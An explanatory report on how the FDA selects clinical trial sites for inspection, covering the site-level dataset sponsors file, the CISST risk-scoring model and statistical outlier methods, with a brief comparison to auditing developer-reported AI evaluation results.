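# How the FDA chooses clinical trial sites to inspect, and what that offers audits of AI evaluations

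## How clinical trial data reach the FDA and why only some sites are inspected

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, relying mostly on data that the companies themselves collect and submit. In clinical site inspections, FDA staff visit hospitals and clinics where patients took a drug and compare the submitted results with the original records. These inspections are part of the agency's Bioresearch Monitoring programme (BIMO), which covers inspections and data audits of research on the products the FDA regulates. Inspectors visit only a small share of the sites in a large trial. The FDA chooses these sites partly by looking for warning signs in the data that companies report.

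### Who runs a trial

The sponsor is the company that runs a drug trial and submits its results. Its case for approval rests mainly on one or a few pivotal trials, which are meant to establish that the drug is safe and effective. Pivotal trials usually run at more than one site, and a single trial may have dozens or hundreds, according to *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. At each site, a clinical investigator, generally a physician, conducts the research under the protocol, the written plan that every site has to follow. This doctor often also provides the patients' ordinary care.

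A sponsor can transfer some or all of its duties to a contract research organisation, a firm paid to oversee or conduct parts of trials. The sponsor remains responsible to the FDA for the application. An institutional review board, independent of the sponsor and investigator, reviews the ethics and safety of the study but does not verify the data.

### The path of one measurement

A case that the FDA uses to train clinical investigators illustrates how trial data reach the agency. Alfaro (2024), in *FDA’s Good Clinical Practice Compliance Review for NDAs and BLAs* (the two main kinds of marketing application), described a randomised trial of a drug given by three-hour infusion. The main result was the change in patients' scores on a rating scale. A doctor examined each patient, scored ten domains from 0 to 6 for severity, and entered the scores in an electronic device. The protocol required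 the doctor to do this before the infusion began.

At one site the time stamps did not fit. Two patients' infusions ended at 12:30 and 12:40, and the device logged the start of their ratings at 12:45 and 12:52. The device had not broken down, and there was no paper record of an earlier examination. The clinical investigator said the examining doctor had assessed the patients on time and entered the scores afterwards from memory, which meant recalling ten ratings for two or more patients three hours later. For some patients the doctor had also logged in under a colleague's name. This matters because the examining doctor was not supposed to have access to side effects or laboratory results, which can reveal who is receiving the drug.

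All of those scores may have been right, but nobody can now show that they were. The trouble arose at the first step, in the source records, as inspectors call the original documents made at the site, such as patient charts or, in this trial, the entries on the device. Problems can arise even earlier. GAO describes a warning letter to a clinical investigator who enrolled patients who did not meet the entry criteria and gave doses outside the required schedule. Even if staff copied such a patient's data accurately at every later stage, the result would still be misleading. Complaints to the FDA also include allegations of falsification.

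The scores go from the site to the sponsor's database, either directly from a device or after site staff type them in from the chart. Staff can make copying errors at this step or leave out a side effect, and the omission can go unnoticed because it leaves no gap in the database. The sponsor or its contractor must monitor the sites and query entries that look wrong, which removes many mistakes. Monitors are less likely to notice a false value that looks plausible.

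Next, the sponsor's statisticians pool the data from all the sites. They decide, ideally by rules fixed in advance, which patients to count and how to treat missing values, then calculate the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on the comparison treatment. This average doesn't show what each site contributed. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients, half of them on the drug, and a site with ten patients invents a 10-point improvement for each of its five treated patients. The treated group's average would move by 0.1 points. If a site did the same for 50 treated patients, the average would move by a full point, which would be enough to change the conclusion in many trials.

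The last step is the marketing application, in which the sponsor sends its reports and datasets to the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research. Reviewers there can rerun the sponsor's statistics and may catch a faulty analysis, but they can't tell from their desks whether a doctor made a rating at nine in the morning or filled it in from memory after lunch. The FDA gives essentially this reason for its inspections, saying that it has to ensure the integrity of submitted data because its approval decisions rest on them.

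### Who chooses and who visits

Two FDA offices share the work of inspecting sites. The Office of Scientific Investigations (OSI), inside the drug centre, picks the sites together with the reviewers and statisticians assessing the drug, and sends out an assignment that may name particular points to examine. Field staff of the Office of Inspections and Investigations (OII), until recently called the Office of Regulatory Affairs, make the visit and write the report. OSI then judges how serious the findings are and advises the reviewers on whether they can rely on the data. The two offices stay in touch throughout, and OSI staff sometimes join the visit as subject experts. The FDA calls both its field staff and the doctors who run the sites "investigators", so "inspector" is a safer term for the official.

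No law or regulation requires the FDA to inspect trial sites, and an application can be approved without an inspection. According to Alfaro, OSI usually requests inspections of clinical investigators when the drug's active ingredient is new, or when a sponsor wants approval for a new dose, population or disease. Large departures from the protocol or signs that doctors knew who was on the drug can also prompt a request.

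### Why the FDA samples

Clinical trials have too many sites for the FDA to inspect them all. FDA researchers who examined five marketing applications counted an average of 304 sites per application. In *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025) counted 2,836 completed review-based inspections (those made to support the review of an application) for the drug centre from 2017 to 2023. That is about 405 a year, and roughly one in seven was of a sponsor or a contract research organisation instead of a site.

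FDA officials told GAO that they generally pick three to five clinical investigators per application. For an application with 304 sites, that is between 1 and 1.6 percent of them. The average of 304 comes from only five applications, so it may not be representative, and for a drug with only 30 sites the same three to five visits would cover a tenth or more. According to FDA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Annual Report* (2024), OSI completed inspection summaries for 128 applications and supplements that year. At 304 sites each, visiting every site would take some 39,000 inspections, close to a century's work at the recent pace. If the true average were a tenth of that, the FDA would still need nearly ten times its present capacity to visit every site.

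The FDA also can't inspect every clinical investigator in turn, as it might with factories. GAO compares the roughly 4,800 drug manufacturing establishments, which must register with the FDA and keep producing year after year, with clinical investigators, who don't register. One FDA database lists more than 350,000 investigators, and many take part in only one study. By the time a marketing application arrives, the trial is usually over, so an inspection can no longer correct how the site ran it and can only help reviewers decide how much to trust the data.

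Inspection capacity has also shrunk. GAO's series covers all the drug centre's clinical research inspections, including those of ethics boards and bioequivalence studies (tests of whether a generic drug is absorbed like the original) and visits prompted by complaints. The table also shows the review-based inspections that McGuire and colleagues counted and the number of BIMO inspectors in post. GAO reports inspector numbers from fiscal 2018, the first full year of a specialised workforce. GAO uses fiscal years, which begin in October, while McGuire and colleagues use calendar years.

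| Year | All drug-related clinical research inspections | Review-based inspections | Inspectors in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 976 | 527 | – |
| 2018 | 924 | 465 | 108 |
| 2019 | 891 | 461 | 100 |
| 2020 | 541 | 284 | 101 |
| 2021 | 477 | 350 | 97 |
| 2022 | 537 | 346 | 86 |
| 2023 | 306 (to 1 March) | 403 | 102 |

FDA officials gave GAO two explanations for the fall in inspections, the COVID-19 pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. The pandemic explains the sharp drop in 2020, when the agency suspended all but its most urgent inspections. Officials attributed the low number in fiscal 2022 mostly to staffing, though the agency was also still holding back many foreign inspections in the first half of that year. The number of inspectors can't fully explain the decline, because it fell by 14 percent between fiscal 2019 and 2022 while inspections fell by 40 percent. Inspectors' experience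 probably matters too, since a new inspector needs up to a year before working alone on basic domestic inspections and two to three years for foreign ones, and colleagues who train newcomers complete fewer inspections of their own. Officials thought the programme would require about 220 inspectors, twice as many as it had, to fully meet its needs.

Counts recovered somewhat after that. The FDA did 306 inspections in the first five months of fiscal 2023, a pace of more than 700 a year. For fiscal 2024, FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 777 drug-centre inspections. Of these, 663 fall into the categories that GAO counted, including 395 inspections of clinical investigators. These figures don't extend GAO's series, because the FDA assigns each inspection to the year in which it settled the final classification, which may be long after the visit. Small differences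 in method change the totals a good deal. For clinical investigators across the whole agency, the metrics give 609 inspections in fiscal 2024, while another set of FDA slides gives 692.

The news since then concerns the agency as a whole more than its trial inspectors. The FDA says it lost a fifth of its review staff in 2025 (Gingery 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*), and it was still short of people afterwards (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Reviewers help choose sites and act on what inspectors find, so these losses affect the inspection programme even if every inspector stayed. In August 2026 two senior officials, writing for the FDA (2026), acknowledged "finite inspectional resources" and announced a new council to coordinate inspections across the agency. The heads of its medical centres have also promised more resources for overseeing foreign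 trial sites, according to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. There is room for more oversight abroad, since GAO found that about two thirds of the clinical investigators in a subset of recent applications worked outside the United States, while most FDA inspections of clinical investigators took place inside it.

### The clock

Deadlines also constrain the FDA's inspections. Sponsors pay fees that help fund the agency's reviews, and in return it commits to deadlines. It aims to finish reviewing a standard new drug, including any inspections, within 10 months of filing, and a priority drug, such as one that significantly improves on existing treatments, within six. Its staff aim to meet and name the sites they want to inspect within 45 days of receiving a standard application, or 30 days for a priority one. About half of the inspections that McGuire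 and colleagues studied supported priority applications.

So OSI has to choose sites when the review has barely begun. An inspector must then arrange the visit, make it, and write a report, which typically takes 30 days, and OSI must assess the findings before the reviewers decide. From fiscal 2018 to July 2023, about 30 percent of clinical investigator inspections needed extensions beyond the date the drug centre had requested. FDA officials told GAO that staff used to spend a long time searching applications for sites to inspect, and that the agency missed review goals as a result. The agency therefore began asking sponsors for a standard electronic summary of each site.

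### Results that AI developers report

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier models, also publish results about their own products. A frontier AI evaluation tests what such a model can do or how it behaves. Staff give the model tasks, such as solving programming problems or breaking into a mock computer network, and score what it produces. The software and settings that present the tasks and score the answers are called the harness. Staff also use prompts, tools or extra training to try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. Two teams that test the same model on the same tasks can get quite different scores if their harnesses or elicitation differ. The public sees a developer-reported result, often a single percentage that summarizes a great many attempts.

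Developers run most of these tests themselves, often before outsiders can use the model. Outsiders can repeat some of them, when the tasks are public, the model is available and the developer has described the harness in enough detail. They can't repeat others because the tasks are private, or because the developer tested an internal version without the public version's safeguards. Repeating a test also takes time and money, so someone has to choose which ones to repeat. An auditor would be in roughly the same position as OSI in the first weeks of a review, with many results from the party that has the most to gain from them and the ability to check only a few. The FDA looks for clues in the submission itself about where to check.

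## What drug sponsors must file so that the FDA can choose sites

Sponsors include a package in a marketing application so that the FDA can plan its inspections. The package covers only pivotal trials and has three parts: information about each study, listings of every patient at each site, and a site-level dataset that summarizes each site in a few rows. FDA's *Standardized Format for Electronic Submission of NDA and BLA Content* (2024) is the main guidance on the package, and FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring Technical Conformance Guide* (2024) gives the layout field by field.

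### Information about each study

For each pivotal trial, the sponsor lists every site, with the clinical investigator's name and the site's address and contact details. The list must include sites that screened patients but enrolled none. In the template, an asterisk marks sites whose participation the sponsor ended early or where it had the investigator replaced. A reviewer choosing sites would want to know that, and the site-level dataset has no field for it.

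The sponsor also lists the firms it hired for the trial, what each one did (such as monitoring sites or distributing the drug), whether the firm took on any of the sponsor's legal duties, and where the documents are now. Without this list, an inspector could go to the wrong company or to an address where the records are no longer kept. Finally, the sponsor files the protocol, all its amendments, and the case report form on which sites record each patient's data. The FDA wants every version because an inspector has to judge a procedure by the rules in force on the day it was done.

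### Patient listings

The listings are for the inspectors, who compare them with the source records. For each site the sponsor prepares ten, of which five concern who was in the trial:

- everyone who consented, including those who failed screening, with the reason
- whether each patient met each entry criterion
- the treatment each patient was assigned and, if it differed, the one received
- who stopped the treatment or left the study, when and why
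- which patients the statisticians counted, and why they left others out

The other five cover adverse events (any medical problem during the trial, whatever its cause), protocol deviations, efficacy results, other medicines, and safety tests such as blood work. For each adverse event, the sponsor gives both its own opinion and the clinical investigator's on whether the event was serious, so a reader can see where they disagreed.

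The efficacy listing must contain raw data as well as calculated results. If patients in a pain trial kept a diary, for example, the sponsor must list the diary scores as well as their average. For the infusion trial that Alfaro described, the listing would contain all ten ratings for each patient. But the FDA doesn't ask for the time of each rating, so the late entries in that trial might not have been visible in the listing.

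Sponsors file the listings as PDFs, which are easy for an inspector to read alongside a patient's chart but awkward to calculate from. The FDA said in the first version of its *Bioresearch Monitoring Technical Conformance Guide* (2018) that it was developing tools to extract the listings from the standard datasets that sponsors submit. It was still developing them in September 2024.

### The site-level dataset

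The site-level dataset is a single file, clinsite.xpt, for the whole application. It has one row for each combination of trial, site, treatment arm and primary endpoint (the main result the trial set out to measure). In a two-arm trial with one primary endpoint, each site takes up two rows, so a file for 304 such sites would have about 600 rows, which one person could sort in a spreadsheet.

Each row has 41 variables. The FDA numbers them but doesn't group them by what they might reveal, so the grouping and the last column here are interpretation.

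| Group | Variables | What a reviewer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, sponsor and arm (12) | STUDYID, TITLE, SPONCNT, SPONSOR, IND, UNDERIND, NDA, BLA, SUPPNUM, SITEID, ARM, COHORT | A change of sponsor during the trial; a site that worked outside an FDA investigational drug application |
| Enrollment and screening (3) | SCREEN, SAFPOP, EFFPOP | A site big enough to sway the result; one that rejects hardly anyone |
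| Discontinuations (2) | DISCSTUD, DISCTRT | Many patients leaving, or none |
| Efficacy by arm (6) | ENDPOINT, ENDPTYPE, TRTEFFR1, TRTEFFR2, CENSOR1, CENSOR2 | A drug that works far better here than elsewhere |
| Adverse events and deaths (3) | NSAE, SAE, DEATH | Events that staff may have failed to report |
| Protocol deviations (2) | IMPDEV, NOIMPDEV | Careless work, or careless recording of it |
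| Financial interests (1) | FINLDISC | An investigator with money at stake |
| Investigator's name and contact details (6) | LASTNAME, FRSTNAME, MINITIAL, PHONE, FAX, EMAIL | Whom to look up and call |
| Location (6) | COUNTRY, STATE, CITY, POSTAL, STREET, STREET1 | Where the inspector would have to go |

SAFPOP is the safety population, usually everyone who took at least one dose, and EFFPOP is the group the sponsor used for its main efficacy analysis. SCREEN is the total number of people screened at the site, which the sponsor repeats in each of the site's rows. DISCTRT counts patients who stopped taking the drug, even if they stayed in the study, and DISCSTUD counts patients who left the study. NSAE and SAE count non-serious and serious adverse events, not patients, and SAE leaves out deaths.

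The sponsor decides which deviations are important, meaning that they might significantly affect the data or the patients' rights, safety or well-being. FINLDISC is the total financial interest that the investigator and the other doctors at the site disclosed. Sponsors enter it as above or below $25,000, as "unknown", or as "masked" if they have the figure and are withholding it.

TRTEFFR1 and TRTEFFR2 give the result for the safety and efficacy populations. Depending on the endpoint, the result may be a proportion of patients, a mean, a median or a number of events. For trials that measure the time until an event such as a heart attack, CENSOR1 and CENSOR2 give the number of patients who had not had the event when observation ended. None of the 41 variables records how long patients were under observation, so a site that joined late may report few adverse events because its patients had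 less time to have them.

The FDA may come to give a site's location more weight. According to Mondaq's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil And Oversight Tools On Global Clinical Trial Data*, the agency plans to conduct more foreign inspections and refine the risk criteria it uses to pick sites.

### Two rows from an invented site

Suppose a trial has 300 patients in each arm and its endpoint is the proportion of patients who respond to treatment. Across all sites, 48 percent respond on the drug and 15 percent on placebo, in both populations. About a third of candidates fail screening, and patients have about two adverse events each. The file's entry for site 017 is shown below, with the identifying fields and the blank CENSOR fields left out.

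| ARM | SCREEN | SAFPOP | EFFPOP | DISCSTUD | DISCTRT | TRTEFFR1 | TRTEFFR2 | NSAE | SAE | DEATH | IMPDEV | NOIMPDEV | FINLDISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 44 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | >= $25,000 |
| Placebo | 44 | 20 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | >= $25,000 |

A reviewer would probably notice the 81 percent first. The site also treated 41 of the 44 people it screened, and none dropped out. Its patients had seven adverse events, when about 80 would be expected from the rate in the rest of the trial. All this may be innocent, since an experienced clinic can search its own charts and invite only patients who are likely to qualify, and its patients may be less ill than those at other sites. But a site that invented patients, or failed to ask real ones about side effects, could report the same numbers.

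In the placebo row, five of the 20 patients responded (0.25), but only two of the 17 in the efficacy population did (0.12). So the three patients whom the sponsor left out had all responded. The three important deviations in that arm may explain why they were left out, and the exclusions may be proper. A reviewer would still want to know whether patients on the drug with similar deviations stayed in, and whether anyone deciding on the exclusions knew the results. The listing of study populations should give the reasons for the exclusions.

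The reviewer can also calculate how much site 017 affects the result. Without it, 127 of 279 patients on the drug and 40 of 280 on placebo responded, a difference of 31 percentage points instead of 33. The trial's conclusion would still hold, which might be a reason not to use one of the three to five inspections there.

### What the reviewer now has to calculate

The 2018 version of the file had 39 variables, and three of them held the results of some of this arithmetic. TRTEFFS was the standard deviation of an arm's result at the site. Statisticians would more often call this the standard error, and it measures how far the result might vary by chance. SITEEFFE was the site's treatment effect, in the same form as the sponsor's main analysis, such as a difference in proportions, and SITEEFFS was the standard deviation of that effect. The FDA dropped SITEEFFE and SITEEFFS in July 2020 and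 TRTEFFS in August 2022. It gave no reasons in its revision history, which spells the first two SITEFFE and SITEFFS.

For proportions, a reviewer can calculate all three. The effect is the result in one arm minus the result in the other. The standard error for an arm with n patients and a response rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the FDA's 2018 sample data, an arm with 26 patients and a rate of 0.48 has a TRTEFFS of 0.098, which matches the formula. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two arms' squared standard errors.

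This gives site 017 an effect of 0.56 in the safety population, with a standard error of 0.13. The effect is 1.8 standard errors above the trial's 0.33, and in a trial with a hundred sites a few would land that far out by luck. In the efficacy population the effect is 0.69 with a standard error of 0.12, or 3.1 standard errors above, which is much harder to explain by luck. Most of the difference between the two populations comes from leaving out three patients. The older file had only one result per arm, for the safety population, so it would not have shown this difference. The FDA added the efficacy population in the same 2022 revision that removed TRTEFFS.

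Losing the old fields may not have mattered much for proportions, because sponsors could calculate the values as they liked. In the 2018 guide, the FDA gives no formula for SITEEFFS and only asks sponsors to explain their method. In the FDA's sample, the first site has a SITEEFFS of 0.1405, but the usual calculation gives 0.120. If sponsors' methods varied that much, reviewers may have been better off calculating the value themselves. That may be why the FDA dropped the field, but this is a guess.

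For endpoints measured on a scale, such as blood pressure, the loss is more serious. The file now gives each arm's mean but not the spread around it. Suppose two sites each report an average improvement of 6 points in 20 patients. If individual results at the first site typically differ from the mean by 10 points, its standard error is 2.2. If they differ by only 1 point at the second, its standard error is 0.2, and a reviewer should ask why its patients are so alike. The two sites look the same in today's file, so the reviewer needs the individual values, from the listings or from the patient-level datasets elsewhere in the application, to tell them apart. Reviewers also need individual data for trials that measure the time until an event, because a hazard ratio (which compares how fast events occur in the two arms) requires each patient's follow-up time.

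In 2020 the FDA also replaced PROTVIOL, a single count of all protocol violations, with separate counts of important and other deviations. The FDA can now distinguish a site with thirty late visits from one with thirty ineligible patients, provided that the sponsor classified the deviations correctly.

### From a draft to a requirement

The FDA published its first draft guidance on summary site data in December 2012 and replaced it with a broader draft in February 2018. It issued the final version in December 2024, after revising the technical guide three times. According to the official notice, *Standardized Format for Electronic Submission of Marketing Application Content* (2024), the agency made several clarifications after public comments. The list of sites includes those that only screened patients or obtained their consent, and the list of contractors includes firms that did work without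 taking on legal duties. The agency also clarified which supplements (applications to change an approved drug's terms) the rules cover.

FDA guidance is ordinarily advice, but Congress has allowed the agency to use it to set binding formats for electronic applications. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 December 2024, and it binds sponsors after 24 months. The requirement therefore starts on 6 December 2026, or on 9 December if the period is counted from the official notice. The agency repeated the 24-month rule in *CDER Bioresearch Monitoring* (2025), a webinar for sponsors, and in April 2026 its listing of the guidance showed no new date.

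The technical guide, which contains the 41 variables, remains formally non-binding, and it says sponsors may use another approach that satisfies the law. Sponsors will have to file the package electronically, but the FDA still only recommends the field-by-field layout. Few sponsors are likely to use a different one, since a file that the agency's software can't read could lead to questions during a review with a deadline.

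### Common filing errors

Beers (2025) reports in *Common Issues in BIMO Clinical Site Dataset Packages* that mistakes in these files are common, but gives no figures for how often each one occurs. Beers works for Pinnacle 21, a company that sells software for checking such files. Many of the mistakes are minor, such as files in the wrong folder, abbreviated or misspelled state names, and whole numbers with ".0" on the end.

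Other errors could change which site looks suspicious. Some sponsors leave out sites where every candidate failed screening. Some count only the patients in each arm as screened, so the site seems to have turned nobody away. Others count dropouts from outside the safety population, so a site can end up with more dropouts than patients. One file gave a safety population of zero in every row, with no explanation. Beers also warns against entering an efficacy result of 0 for an arm with no patients, because a reader can't tell a missing result from a real one.

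A worked example in *A Practical Approach to Multiple-Period CLINSITE Preparation*, by Alnylam Pharmaceuticals staff (Huang, Plaisted and Bodepudi, 2026), contains that mistake. The endpoint is a rate of harmful events, so a 0 for an empty arm looks like a perfect result. The trial also had two phases, and the FDA's layout has no field for phase. Adding one would have triggered warnings in the checking software, so Huang and colleagues put the phase in the trial's identification number. One site in their made-up data has two patients, who are counted in four rows, one for each combination of phase and endpoint. Adding up the rows would give eight patients instead of two.

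The FDA's sample has errors too. In the technical guide's first example, site 001 screened 61 people but has 54 in the efficacy population of each arm, 108 in all.

### Who supplies the data

The sponsor prepares a file that the FDA uses to help choose which of the sponsor's sites to inspect. The drug centre's scoring model, the Clinical Investigator Site Selection Tool (CISST), uses this file to rank sites. Sponsors have little room for judgement over a field such as DEATH, but a good deal when deciding whether a deviation was important, which patients belong in the efficacy population and how to summarise a result. A sponsor could therefore make a troubled site look ordinary without entering any false numbers.

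The FDA can recalculate most of the counts in the site-level dataset from the patient-level data in the same application, so a sponsor that altered only the site-level dataset would risk being caught. Recalculating doesn't help if the patient-level data are wrong.

The file has no field for earlier inspections of an investigator or for complaints about a site. The FDA has to get that information from its own records, which staff can search by the name and address the sponsor supplies. In the guidance, the FDA says only that its model uses "an array of risk parameters" and draws on the site-level dataset. Many investigators take part in just one study, as GAO noted, so the FDA will often have no records on them and will have to rely mostly on the sponsor's numbers for their sites.

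## How the FDA scores and ranks trial sites

The FDA's guidance for sponsors gives few details of its scoring model, but FDA staff have described more of it elsewhere. Before the model, the agency chose sites mostly by size. *Clinical Trials Face New Enforcement Models* (Wechsler, 2010) reported that the FDA usually inspected four or five sites per application, generally ones with high enrollment in pivotal trials. This was sensible because a large site affects the result more than a small one, but it ignored the site's record and anything odd in its data, and sponsors could easily guess which sites would be inspected.

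In 2010 the drug centre began to pilot CISST, a tool that combines sponsors' data with the FDA's own so that staff can pick sites early in a review. The reasons included the growing number of sites, review deadlines and differences in how FDA staff chose sites, according to *Standardizing Data within the Inspection Site Selection Process* (2024). That page is from PHUSE, an association of clinical data specialists that worked on the data with the FDA. Site selection did become faster. Jean Mulinde, an adviser at OSI, told a conference that the office was choosing sites for priority applications in less than 30 days, though it still struggled to meet the 45-day goal for standard ones, according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials.

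### How the score works

CISST's developers interviewed experts in four FDA offices, which dealt with statistics, compliance, new drugs and business data. Hein, Rantou and Schuette (2019), in *Comparing methods for clinical investigator site inspection selection*, describe the process briefly. The experts named 21 attributes of a site or study that might be related to what an inspector would find there, and in a second round of interviews they ranked the attributes by importance. The developers then wrote an algorithm that converts each attribute to a measure of risk, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. In symbols, the risk score of site i is

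R_i = Σ_k w_k f_k(x_ik)

where x_ik is the value of attribute k at site i, f_k is the function that converts this value to a risk, w_k is the weight of the attribute, and the sum runs over all the attributes.

The functions are needed because the attributes come in different units, and it would make no sense to add 50 patients to two deaths and one past inspection. A function can also treat both ends of a range as risky. Very few adverse events can be a warning sign, as at site 017, but very many may mean that a site treats its patients badly, so f_k might be high for both and low in between. This example is hypothetical, because the FDA hasn't published its functions.

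Suppose a scoring model has three attributes, each converted to a number between 0 and 1. Enrollment is the site's number of participants divided by the largest site's. The efficacy outlier is the distance between the site's result and the trial's, in standard errors, divided by three. The inspection record is 0 if the FDA found nothing wrong at its last inspection, 0.5 if it has never inspected the site, and 1 if it found serious problems. The last two columns show the scores of three invented sites under two sets of weights, with the weights listed in the same order as the attributes.

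| Site | Enrollment | Efficacy outlier | Inspection record | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The FDA would inspect site A first and site B last under the first set of weights, and do the reverse under the second. So an outsider who knows the attributes but not the weights can infer very little about which sites the FDA will choose.

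The scores also compare sites only within one application. Hein and colleagues write that CISST's scores are relative to the data that staff are analysing, so there is no general rule such as "inspect every site above 0.6". In the invented model, if site A took part in a different trial, where the largest site was four times its size, its enrollment value would fall from 1 to 0.25 and its first score from 0.75 to 0.37, with no change in the site itself. Every application has a top-ranked site, even if all its sites did excellent work.

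Hein and colleagues used the score as an indicator of how likely a site was to be classed as Official Action Indicated (OAI), the most serious of the FDA's three inspection results. The score isn't a probability, because its weights came from experts' opinions. A site that scores 0.70 isn't necessarily twice as likely to have serious problems as one that scores 0.35. The developers could in principle have estimated the weights from past inspections, but the FDA classes only about 1 percent of inspected sites as OAI, which leaves few cases to learn from.

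Two choices about the data can also change a ranking. The first is whether staff calculate one score for the whole site, or one for each treatment arm and keep the higher. In the invented file for site 017, all three important protocol deviations were in the placebo arm, and a whole-site score would spread them over both arms. The second is how to treat blank fields. CISST can score a site with missing data, which is useful because financial disclosures were almost entirely missing from some of the files that Hein and colleagues used. They don't explain how CISST treats a blank. If a blank counts as no risk, sites whose sponsor leaves the disclosure field empty get a lower score than sites whose sponsor reports a large payment.

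### What the FDA has made public about the attributes

In 2010 the FDA expected to issue guidance explaining its algorithm, according to Wechsler. It doesn't appear to have done so, and no public document seems to give the weights, the functions or the full list of 21 attributes. The public details come from conference talks and a privacy form that the FDA filled in.

| Attribute | Who has described it |
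|---|---|
| Type of application | Wechsler |
| Importance and complexity of the study | Wechsler |
| Site location, regional and country information | Wechsler; Applied Clinical Trials |
| Enrollment | Wechsler; Applied Clinical Trials |
| Efficacy results | Wechsler; Applied Clinical Trials |
| Adverse events | Wechsler (serious ones); Applied Clinical Trials |
| Protocol violations | Wechsler; Applied Clinical Trials |
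| Patients who discontinued | Wechsler |
| Financial interests | Wechsler; Applied Clinical Trials |
| Data irregularities and outliers | Applied Clinical Trials |
| Differences between treatment arms | Applied Clinical Trials |
| Inspection history | Applied Clinical Trials |
| Investigator's experience | Applied Clinical Trials |

Some items on Wechsler's list probably cover more than one of the 21, and the list dates from the pilot, so the FDA may have changed it since. The type of application is the same for every site in an application, so it adds the same amount to each site's score and can't affect the ranking. It could only help the FDA decide which applications deserve more inspections, and the scores aren't suited to that if they can't be compared between applications.

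FDA's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2024) describes the data sources for the CDER Site Selection Tool (CDER is the FDA's drug centre). The form doesn't mention CISST, but the system does the same job and is probably its current version. The tool takes in data from sponsors, internal FDA systems and public sources, including the type and number of studies and records of past inspections and complaints. So the FDA can add investigators' past records, where they exist, to the sponsors' files, which lack them.

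Keeping the weights secret makes it harder for sponsors to make judgement calls, such as which deviations to count as important, with the score in mind. But it also means that nobody outside the FDA can check whether the weights are sensible.

### Why size and unusual results matter together

Enrollment and efficacy results appear in both public accounts of CISST, and a worked example shows why the FDA would want both. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each arm. About 50 percent respond on the drug and 30 percent on placebo, a difference of 0.20. Two of its sites report much better results:

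| | Larger site | Smaller site |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per arm | 50 | 6 |
| Responders on the drug | 36 (72%) | 5 (83%) |
| Responders on placebo | 14 (28%) | 2 (33%) |
| Difference | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Standard error | 0.096 | 0.277 |
| z | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Trial's difference without the site | 0.187 | 0.198 |

The standard errors use the whole trial's response rates, so with n patients per arm the formula is √(0.5 × 0.5/n + 0.3 × 0.7/n). The z value is the site's distance from 0.20 divided by its standard error, so for the larger site it is (0.44 − 0.20)/0.096, or 2.5.

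The smaller site's difference is larger but less surprising, because it would drop from 0.50 to 0.33 if one fewer treated patient had responded. A site with six patients per arm can get a z above 2.5 only if all six patients on the drug respond and none on placebo do. A small site could therefore invent quite a lot of data without standing out on this measure.

The smaller site also could not change the trial's result much. It has 0.6 percent of the patients, and without it the drug's advantage would be (0.20 − 0.006 × 0.50)/0.994, or 0.198. The larger site has 5 percent, and without it the advantage would be (0.20 − 0.05 × 0.44)/0.95, or about 0.187. Neither site matters much in this trial, because the drug's advantage is about nine times its standard error.

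In a closer trial, the larger site could decide the outcome. Suppose the response rates are 35 and 30 percent, a difference of 0.05, and the trial's z is 2.4, above the usual threshold of 1.96. A site with 5 percent of the patients and a difference of 0.29 would again have a z of about 2.5. Without that site, the trial's difference would fall to 0.037 and its z to 1.7, too low to show by the usual standard that the drug works. A reviewer with only a few inspections to assign would have good reason to send one there.

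Honest sites can produce unusual results too. If results follow a normal curve, an honest site has a 1.2 percent chance of a z above 2.5 or below −2.5 by luck alone. Among 300 honest sites large enough for the curve to apply, about four would have such a z, two of them with results that make the drug look better. If the FDA inspected only the most unusual sites, it could easily use all its three to five visits on ones that had merely been lucky or unlucky. It adds size, inspection history and other attributes to the score partly to choose among the unusual sites.

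### Testing each site against all the others

An alternative is to drop the experts' weights and look for sites whose data differ statistically from the rest. The FDA has explored this with CluePoints, a Belgian company whose software is called Statistical Monitoring Applied to Research Trials (SMART). Venet and colleagues set out the approach in 2012, and Hein and colleagues summarise it. The approach assumes that data from all sites should be alike, apart from chance and differences the trial's design explains, such as patients of different ethnicities in different countries.

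The software compares one site's data with the data from all the others, variable by variable. Each comparison gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the site were like the rest. Hein and colleagues used ten variables for each site in their study of CISST and other methods. Chance is a bigger problem here because each site is tested many times. Even at a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of 2.5, about 35 of 300 honest sites would fail at least one of ten independent tests.

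SMART therefore combines each site's p-values into a weighted geometric mean, P. The weights account for overlap between tests, since a site with many adverse events will often have many serious ones too. The site's data inconsistency score is −log(P), so smaller p-values give a higher score. Hein and colleagues flagged a site as atypical if P was below 0.05.

Because of this averaging, SMART is good at finding a site that is slightly odd in many ways, as one with invented patients might be, but it could miss a site that recorded everything properly except the main outcome. With ten equally weighted tests, a site with a p-value of 0.04 on every test has a P of 0.04 and gets a flag. A site with 0.0001 on one test and 0.5 on the other nine has a P of 0.21 and doesn't get a flag, although its lowest p-value is far more extreme than any at the first site.

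The share of honest sites flagged at the 0.05 cutoff depends on how correlated the ten tests are. If the tests were fully independent, fewer than one honest site in 100,000 would have a geometric mean that low. If they all measured the same thing, 5 percent would. Real data lie somewhere in between, so a flag is harder to interpret than an ordinary p-value.

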